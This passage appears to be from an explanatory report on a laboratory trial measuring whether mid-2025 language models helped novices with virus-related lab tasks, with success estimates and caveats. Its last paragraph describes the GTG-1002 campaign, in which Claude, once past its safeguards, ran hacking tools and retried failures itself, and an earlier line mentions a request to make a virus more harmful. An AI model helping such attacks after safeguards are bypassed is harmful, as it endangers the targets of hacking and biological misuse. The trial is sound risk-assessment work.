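The participants' difficulties fit the idea that novices can't make full use of a model's knowledge. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants with LLMs asked for the right materials about as often as participants without them. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

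For the core tasks as a whole, the researchers estimated from their model that LLMs made success 1.32 times as likely, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Out of 1,000 similar novices in the same laboratory, about 66 would finish with only the internet. With LLMs, about 87 would finish, though anything from 45 to 155 would be consistent with the data. Most people would fail either way, but even a few extra successes would matter if the virus were dangerous.

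Outside the trial, novices would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, which the researchers provided. WDBO, a US radio station, reports that Anthropic's September findings include a request for help making a virus more harmful, but the request doesn't show that the person could have done the laboratory work.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out.

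The trial also can't show how much a jailbreak helps a hacker, because people in the laboratory had to carry out every instruction by hand. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude could run the tools itself and try again when something failed. A novice who gets past a model's safeguards against hacking may therefore have to do far less of the remaining work.
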